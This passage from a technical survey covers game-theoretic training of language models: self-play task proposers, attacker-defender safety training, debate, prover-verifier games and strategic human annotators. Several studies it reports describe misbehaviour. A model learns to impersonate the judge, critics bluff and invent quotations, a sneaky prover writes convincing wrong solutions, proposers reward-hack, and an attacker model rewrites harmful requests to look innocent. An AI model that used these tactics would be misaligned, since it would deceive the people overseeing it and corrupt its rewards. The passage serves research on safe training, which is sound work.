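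More recent systems judge tasks in other ways. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPADE* (2026), the proposer writes an interactive environment as a Python program, along with a hint. The solver tries the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. If the hint raises the average from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 0.6. An environment that is impossible even with the hint earns no reward, and neither does one that is easy without it. Unlike $p(1-p)$, this reward can be positive for a task that the solver never completes alone, provided that it sometimes succeeds with the hint. But the reward alone doesn't rule out useless tasks, such as guessing a random password that the hint reveals.

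Using a model of about 30 billion parameters, SPADE averaged 5.3 points higher than the strongest fixed-environment method across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of tool use.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the same general approach to search. According to the paper, simple questions earn the proposer less as the solver improves, which pushes it toward questions that require several searches. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to turn practical problems, such as planning production, into equations. The proposer writes each problem in words, as equations and as code. Optimization software finds the correct solution, and the solver has to reach the same solution from the written description alone.

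The proposer gets no reward for an invalid problem and more reward for one whose constraints interact in complicated ways. This worked better than a reward based on the solve rate. However, the software bases its solution on the proposer's equations. If the problem's description doesn't match those equations, the solver can lose reward for interpreting the description correctly.

### Attackers and defenders

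Safety training normally alternates between finding prompts that produce unsafe answers and training the model to handle them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train both sides at once. An attacker with policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, a defender with policy $\pi_D$ writes an answer $y$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1:

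$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe. They assume that a refusal always scores zero. If the defender's answers to some prompt scored below zero, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's payoff negative. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

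The guarantee covers only safety as the reward model scores it, and it requires an exact equilibrium and an attacker that can send any prompt. It also doesn't ensure that the defender is useful. If some prompt has no better answer than a refusal, an attacker that always sends that prompt and a defender that refuses everything are in equilibrium.

To prevent this, the training game includes harmless requests. The attacker rewrites each harmful request to look innocent and each harmless one to look suspicious. If the two parts of the reward have equal weight, the defender's payoffs are as follows.

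| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite payoff, plus a reward for preserving the meaning of the original request. Both players also get rewards for using the right format. The full payoffs therefore don't sum to zero, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to the game the models actually play.

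One network plays both roles, and a classifier judges the requests and answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. "Chat data" means the model also trained on ordinary conversations that included its own earlier answers.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
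| Defender only, fixed attacks, chat data | 12.2% | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, chat data | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, no chat data | 5.4% | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did. The chat data preserved its general usefulness but made it somewhat less safe. Llama-3.1-8B also became much safer, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. The attacker varied its tactics more when the defender kept changing. Against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%.

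Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the zero-sum payoff and the shared network. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful. And a network that can write harmful attacks, they argue, will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, uses two networks with separate objectives:

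$$\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{att}}] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\|\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R_{\mathrm{def}}] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ is the attacker and $\pi$ is the defender. When a request is harmless, the defender gains by answering helpfully, and the attacker gains if the defender avoids it. When a request is harmful, the defender gains by offering safe, related information, and the attacker gains if the defender complies. Gibberish helps neither player. A judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, because Paulus and colleagues consider comparisons more reliable.

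They argue that this game has exactly one equilibrium if each policy is a table of separate probabilities. The KL penalty gives the defender a single best policy for each prompt, and the attacker then has a single best response to it. This assumes that the defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. But the defender sees only the rewritten prompt, so if the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. Requiring the attacker to preserve the original meaning reduces this problem. The equilibrium may also be unsafe, because the KL penalty leaves some probability on any unsafe answer that the reference model could give.

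Paulus and colleagues report that, in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the defender became noticeably safer while keeping or improving its accuracy on general tests. It also balanced safety and usefulness better than the shared-network method in their results. AdvGame changes the payoffs, the judge and the number of networks at once, so this comparison doesn't show that sharing a network was the problem.

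### Better scores do not show an equilibrium

Most of these experiments measure test scores or attack success, not how much a player could gain by changing its policy. The closest evidence comes from attack methods that adapt to the finished defender. Training improved the 14-billion-parameter defender from the shared-network experiments, but it is not close to giving a safe answer to every prompt. One such method succeeded against it 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% before training. Another, which plans over several turns and so goes beyond the one-turn game, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

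An equilibrium also doesn't guarantee ability when a proposer sets the tasks. Suppose the proposer earns $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate, and sets only impossible tasks, while the solver fails at every task it could receive. The solver can't gain by changing its strategy, because its tasks are impossible. The proposer can't gain either, because the solver would fail at any other task too. This is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can do anything useful. Proposer-solver training works because of the path that learning takes, in which tasks become harder at about the rate the solver improves.

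### Does self-play add ability?

A model that answers more questions correctly on the first attempt may have learned something new, or it may only have become more likely to give answers it could already produce. Researchers distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from about 99% to 50%.

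Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they tested Absolute Zero on coding and mathematics problems. The trained models did better when given few attempts and the base models did better when given many, though the base models' advantage was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from sharpening, or concentrating probability on good answers that the base model already gave sometimes. Training also made the outputs less varied, but they stayed more varied when the proposer was frozen.

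Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't go beyond the base model in principle. Once the proposer has set a task, training the solver is ordinary reinforcement learning, which can't raise the probability of an answer from zero. But language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the limit concerns answers too rare to sample. Practice on easier tasks can make such answers less rare, because the same parameters produce the answers to all tasks. Chae and colleagues tested only one system with two model sizes, so their results don't rule out such gains.

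*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that after 200 rounds of self-play on formal mathematical proofs, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. This result is harder to attribute to a slight sharpening of existing abilities. But the smaller model used 6.3 million generations, so it may have found proofs that it could already produce, though very rarely, before self-play. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether self-play gave the model new abilities.

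### Why the gains level off

Self-play could in theory continue indefinitely, but gains usually slow or reverse. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* attributes this to reward hacking by the proposer. A long, artificially complicated problem can have a suitable solve rate without teaching the solver anything useful. The paper adds a third role, a guide that scores problems by how natural they are and how relevant they are to target problems the solver can't yet solve. With the guide, self-play passed the highest solve rate of the strongest reinforcement learning baseline in fewer than 80 rounds.

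*Survive or Collapse* (2026) finds that the choice of reward matters less than the gate, the filter that determines which proposed tasks enter the training data. A strict gate kept training stable with every reward tested, even when the solver earned reward for agreeing with itself, but without a gate, training collapsed with all of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, gives the reward more importance, describing collapse as the default when either the gate or the reward fails.

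When the solver learned only from agreement among its own answers, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up collapse. The proposer concentrated on clean tasks, where the solver could most quickly settle into consistent but wrong answers. Loosening the gate made training measurements unreliable well before it reduced accuracy on separate test problems, so a healthy-looking training curve is poor evidence that self-play is still working.

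Lack of variety is another likely cause. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* finds that the proposer's questions in R-Zero stagnate early, at about the time the solver stops improving. Standard measures of diversity didn't detect the problem.

The proposer and solver usually start from the same model, so the proposer's tasks may teach the solver little. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play keeps working only if new tasks contain information the solver can learn. It notes that existing systems often improve quickly, then collapse as their proposers drift toward trivial or unsolvable tasks. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once this information runs out, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own output. SPADE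 adds outside information by basing its environments on documents from a large text collection, and Liu and colleagues found these documents critical to its success.

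## Can a game reward answers that people cannot check?

The self-play systems that worked best used a program or the rules of a game to decide who had won. For many questions, no program can check the answer, and people cannot check it without help. Some games give another model an incentive to help them. If answering honestly is the best strategy in such a game, developers can use its outcome as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

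### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a false answer loses to a good reply, and Irving and colleagues hope that both models tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They treat the claim as an empirical question.

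Their theoretical argument replaces the human with a judge $H$ that can only make quick checks. Alone, this judge can settle questions that are easy to compute. If one model supplies evidence $x$, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once the evidence is there. With a second model that replies with $y$, a claim $q$ wins if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

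which means that some statement convinces the judge whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as counting primes. There are 6 primes between 1 and 16, but suppose one model, the claimant, says there are 7. The claimant must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The other model, the challenger, then picks the half to dispute.

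| Disputed range | Claimed primes | True primes | Claimant's split | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and the claimant loses. The two counts must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is also false. A range of about a billion numbers needs 30 splits, but the judge still tests only one number. A claimant who starts with the true count can't lose.

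### When neither side can find the flaw

The challenger in this example has to know how many primes each half contains. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models lack.

Barnes described the resulting problem in 2020, after tests with human debaters and judges. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of that report, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate such obfuscated arguments with a number that is the product of two huge primes. The claimant says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime,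 so they know that one of these claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. The challenger can only guess which range to dispute, so the dishonest claimant will probably win.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version of debate in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which loses the advantage of examining only one branch.

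### Estimating instead of challenging

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes the second player's job. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability $p$ is too low ($s=1$), too high ($s=-1$) or about right ($s=0$). The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge. In the last round, the prover receives

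$$s\,(J - p)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses the same amount. Earlier rounds use the same formula, but $J$ comes from a random draw based on the estimator's own probabilities for the next level of subclaims, so the prover gains by spotting inconsistencies. The prover also gets a small initial reward for an answer that agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

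Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator can assign a probability of 0% to the whole argument and 90% to each subclaim, and these probabilities are consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

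The estimator can use the same numbers against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, challenging one of them gains the prover only 0.1, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. The theory therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has $\rho = 10$. A conclusion that follows what most studies find can be more stable. If two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, then $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority.

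To make up for the shrinking errors, the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim it might have to defend, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator with moderately more computing power limits the prover's average payoff to

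$$\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The estimator can make $\eta$ smaller, but the work required grows as $1/\eta^2$. Together, the two bounds imply that the prover answers correctly more than $1-5\epsilon$ of the time in a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. Here $\epsilon$ is now a chosen error level, and the result requires the assumptions to hold for nearly all questions and each player to be within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of its best payoff.

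These margins are tiny. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about 0.0002, although a single last round can be worth up to 1. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, training would have to bring both players within about 0.000002 of their best payoffs. Such differences would be hard to detect with a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates payoffs from samples.

If the prover has no stable argument, it loses even when its answer is right. This makes the game less useful but keeps it safe, since the limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. Both results assume that human judgments of the final subclaims are correct. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by defining stability in terms of each subclaim's overall probability instead of conditional probabilities.

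In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both players on reading-comprehension questions, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Other language models replaced the human judge. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting policy and usually earned a negative reward. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and most of the estimates were close to 50%.

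Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but they don't think the result refutes the theory. Small models, shallow debates and a noisy judge could explain the result just as well. They also trained the estimator to predict the judge's labels rather than to win the game, and they never tested arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

### Training models to debate

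Training has worked better with simpler debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Each debater defended the wrong answer half the time. The judge, another language model, became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not have this effect.

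In that experiment, the debaters couldn't choose their answers, so it doesn't show whether debate teaches a model to answer correctly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems. A generator writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a frozen judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator earns the fraction $r$ of votes that accept the answer, and the critic earns $1-r$. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. The control uses the same judge but no critic.

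| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, but it made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was used, which matters when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

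Slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and they used only about half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistical test overstates the certainty of the results, because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

They looked for signs of equilibrium by pairing each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, neither player was clearly improving and no clear cycles appeared, though a newly trained opponent might still have found a way to win.

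Kenton and colleagues also tried a version of the preference game, in which the judge picked the better of two solutions. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that assessed a single solution, because the choice between solutions depended on things other than correctness. With a second solution, the judge sees an alternative, but nobody has an incentive to point out the flaws in the first.

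### When the judge believes the wrong side

A critic can also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. A critic told to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training but rarely did by the end.

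The generator can still learn to answer correctly when the critic misleads the judge. Suppose criticism leads the judge to reject 40% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. The generator then receives an average reward of 0.60 for a correct answer and 0.20 for a wrong one, so it still has an incentive to be correct. In one experiment with a weakened judge, critics instructed to mislead convinced the judge of arithmetic errors that did not exist, yet the generator's accuracy improved about as much as it did with ordinary critics. If the judge accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, the same reward would train the generator to give wrong answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this could happen once debaters are much more capable than the judge.

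Adding turns to the game can help a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and letting the generator answer the critic helped further. But the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution.

For debate to help, the critic must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They report that the judge's overall capability doesn't predict whether debate will help. People may also benefit from debate where weaker models don't, judging by the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). All the training experiments described above used models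 as judges.

### Provers and verifiers

In a prover-verifier game, only one side argues. The prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a claim, whether or not it is true, while the verifier is rewarded for judging correctly. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 and compared different orders of play, and the order makes a large difference.

Suppose a prover is rewarded whenever a verifier accepts its claim that a number is composite, and 60% of the numbers are composite. If the prover commits to a strategy first, it can send the same message about every number. The verifier's best response is to accept every claim, which makes it right only 60% of the time. If the verifier commits first, it can accept only claims that come with a nontrivial factor, which it checks by division. The prover's best response is to supply such a factor whenever one exists. If the prover can find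 these factors, the verifier is always right.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) applied such a game to grade-school mathematics. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, then trained larger provers against it, and repeated the process. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier trained on the sneaky prover's solutions to get practice with convincing errors.

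A model trained only to be correct wrote solutions that were harder to check. The game made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check but somewhat less accurate. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training against a small verifier therefore also produced errors that fooled people more often.

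Later work calls the loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes it mainly to requiring one model to be both correct and checkable. The paper proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to verify. In equilibrium, the translations are checkable and faithful to the original solutions. In the experiments, training was stable and accuracy did not fall, but the experiments did not measure how well people could check the translations.

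Stable training doesn't show that the players reached this equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their verifier on problems with known answers, and they leave training with few or no known answers to future work. So far, the method makes answers easier for people to check but does not provide a reward for problems whose answers nobody knows.

### Agreement instead of conflict

A language model can give one answer when asked a question and then rate a different answer as more likely to be correct. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, use a cooperative game to reconcile the two. A coin toss decides whether a generator must send a correct or an incorrect answer, and the generator picks one from a list of candidates. A discriminator sees only the chosen answer and guesses which way the coin fell. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, so for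 a given question their average payoff is

$$\frac12\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y\mid v)\,\pi_D(v\mid y)$$

where $v$ is "correct" or "incorrect", $\pi_G$ is the generator's policy and $\pi_D$ is the discriminator's.

Without a further condition, the players could agree on any code, including one in which false answers signal "correct". Each player therefore pays a KL penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the language model's initial probabilities $\pi_G^0$ and $\pi_D^0$. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts each player toward its best response to the average of the other's past policies. At equilibrium,

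$$\pi_G(y\mid v) \propto \pi_G^0(y\mid v)\,e^{\pi_D(v\mid y)/(2\lambda)}, \qquad \pi_D(v\mid y) \propto \pi_D^0(v\mid y)\,e^{\pi_G(y\mid v)/(2\lambda)}$$

Each formula is the RLHF solution with the other player's probability as the reward.

Suppose there are two candidate answers. The generator initially picks the first one 60% of the time when it must send a correct answer and 40% when it must send an incorrect one. The discriminator gives the first candidate a 30% chance of being correct and the second 70%. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the generator's 60% falls to 26% and the discriminator's 30% falls to 14%. Both now favour the second candidate, because the discriminator started out more confident. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the game has one equilibrium where both favour the first candidate and another where both favour the second, so the result can depend on how the search proceeds.

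Like Best-of-Nash, the game changes only how the system chooses among candidate answers, so it needs no reinforcement learning and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Jacob and colleagues report that the method let LLaMA-7B outperform the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several benchmarks. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) develops a related decoding game with a verifier in place of the discriminator.

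The equilibrium guarantees that the two players' answers are consistent with each other, given the penalties, but not that they are true. If the generator and the discriminator start with the same mistake, the game makes both more confident in it, and neither has an incentive to correct it.

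## What if the people giving feedback are players too?

The judges in debates and prover-verifier games can be wrong, but those games give them no reason to lie. People who rate a model's answers may have a reason, because they care which answers the finished model gives. They can misreport their preferences to steer the training. In a more cooperative setup, people act alongside the model and show it what they want. A model that learns from its users' ratings can also learn to influence those users.

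### Misreporting in the three-answer example

In the three-answer example, 25% of annotators rank C first, A second and B last. If everyone is honest, B, their least favourite answer, gets the highest fitted reward. Suppose these annotators instead claim to rank A first, C second and B last, so that they lie only when comparing A with C. If each pair is compared equally often, the highest fitted reward still goes to the answer with the largest sum of winning probabilities.

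| | Honest reports | C's supporters claim to prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Total wins of A | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Total wins of B | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Total wins of C | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| RLHF policy at beta = 0.1 | 6% A, 91% B, 3% C | 67% A, 33% B |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | 100% A |

The answer with the highest reward changes from the group's last choice to its second choice. The lie also moves the equilibrium of the preference game to A, because A now beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. Suppose the group values C at 1, B at 0 and A at $a$. The group gets $0.5a + 0.2$ on average if it is honest and $a$ if it lies, so it does better by lying when $a$ is above 0.4.

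The group can do better still if only some of its members lie. If 14% of all annotators lie and the other 11% in the group are honest, C beats A with 51% of the votes, and the cycle remains. The equilibrium is then 69% A, 3% B and 28% C. Both answers the group likes become more common, so it gains even if it values A very little. But this takes close coordination and a good estimate of everyone else's votes. If slightly more than 15% lie, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C disappears from the equilibrium.

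Each of the other groups can also make its second choice the Condorcet winner by claiming to like it best. If all three groups try this at once, the reported majorities form a cycle in the opposite direction. The equilibrium is then 30% A, 20% B and 50% C, so the most common answer is the true favourite of the smallest group.

A single annotator among thousands would have little effect. The danger is greater when a few people supply most of the comparisons or when a group coordinates.

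### What it costs to make honesty the best strategy

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining different people's preferences don't have this property. In one of its examples, two annotators judge answers by two features, which could be wit and accuracy. The first annotator cares only about wit and the second only about accuracy. One answer scores 1/2 on both features, and another scores 3/4 on wit and 0 on accuracy. If both annotators are honest, the first answer wins because its total value to them is 1, compared with 3/4 for the second. If the first annotator pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like wit, the second answer wins. The first annotator's value then rises from 1/2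 to 3/4, and the other annotator's falls from 1/2 to 0.

In the worst case, one strategic annotator can reduce the average utility from nearly the highest possible value to nearly zero. A strategyproof method would prevent this, but with $k$ annotators, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. The first kind can leave everyone else with nothing, and the second fails when both options are bad.

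Drawing an annotator at random and using their favourite answer is also strategyproof, because a lie changes the result only if the liar is drawn, and then it replaces their favourite with something worse. In the three-answer example, each answer's chance of being chosen would equal its share of first choices. But this method can pass over a compromise that everyone likes. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and another answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. The random draw gives an average utility of 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.9.

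Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by making stronger assumptions. Their method fits a separate reward to each annotator, with a weight for each feature, and uses the median weight for each feature. If three annotators' weights for wit are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third can't raise the median by reporting 5 instead of 0.9, though this would raise the average from 0.53 to 1.9. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

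An annotator's possible gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. With $d$ features, the shortfall from the best average utility is of order

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a measure of how well the data cover the best policy. Doubling the number of annotators therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same. The guarantee also requires that rewards are linear in known features and that a policy can produce any combination of feature values within a certain range. For a language model, this would mean adjusting wit without affecting accuracy or length. And the median must be close to the average when there are many annotators, which fails if a minority cares a great deal about a feature that most people ignore.

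### Charging for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments instead. Several groups share one fine-tuned model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size $w_i$ and a reward model. The provider trains the policy that maximizes the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

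Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating, for example by understating the value of its least favourite response. To prevent this, the provider charges each group for the loss it causes the others:

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy trained on all the reports, $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy trained without group $i$, and $W_{-i}$ is the value of a policy to the other groups minus the penalty. If $v_i$ is the average value of the policy to a member of group $i$, the group's gain after paying is

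$$w_i v_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$$

The group's report can't change the last term. The first two terms add up to the objective that the provider maximizes when the group is honest, so a lie can only lower their sum.

In the three-answer example, suppose there are 100 people who value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference. B has the highest total value, 57.5. The 25 people who prefer C get no value from B, but they pay nothing because B would win without them. If they claim that A is worth 1 and C is worth 0.5, A wins and they gain 12.5 in total. But the value to everyone else falls from 57.5 to 35, so the group must pay the difference of 22.5 and ends up 10 worse off than if it had been honest.

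Calculating the payments exactly requires another training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts, but using checkpoints from the main run weakens the guarantee of honesty, and stopping the extra runs early can produce negative payments. They tested the payments with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, one that valued harmless answers and one that valued humour, and with another pair that valued different qualities in summaries. A group that exaggerated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it valued more, but the payments more than cancelled the gain in every case shown. To save computation, they chose the policy from a small set of blended models instead of doing a full training run for each report. The test illustrates the incentives but doesn't show how real groups would behave.

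Payments suit organizations that buy a model together better than they suit hired annotators, who expect to be paid. According to Cai and colleagues, other researchers have studied how much weight to give each person's feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan that adjusts the weights over time to favour the most accurate annotator. Favouring accuracy makes more sense for questions of fact than for matters of taste.

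### Games in which the person and the model want the same thing

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $r(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$. Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^A$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions. The best pair of policies maximizes

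$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less.

The person has a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, the person makes two items, each either a paperclip worth $\theta$ or a staple worth $1-\theta$, and then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.49$, the person gets the most immediate reward, 1.02, by making two staples. An assistant that expects people to maximize their immediate reward would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in immediate reward to gain 4.1 from what the assistant makes. At the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about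 0.45 and 0.55.

The assistant can do better by asking users what they prefer before it answers. Suppose it has to answer a user who is equally likely to be any of the 100 people in the payment example. If it answers at once, its best choice is B, with an average value of 0.575. If it asks first, it can provide a value of 1, so asking is worthwhile unless the burden on the user exceeds 0.425. Waiting can also help. If a correct action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one loses 1, acting has a positive expected reward only when the assistant is more than 50% sure. Below that, it does better to keep watching the person.

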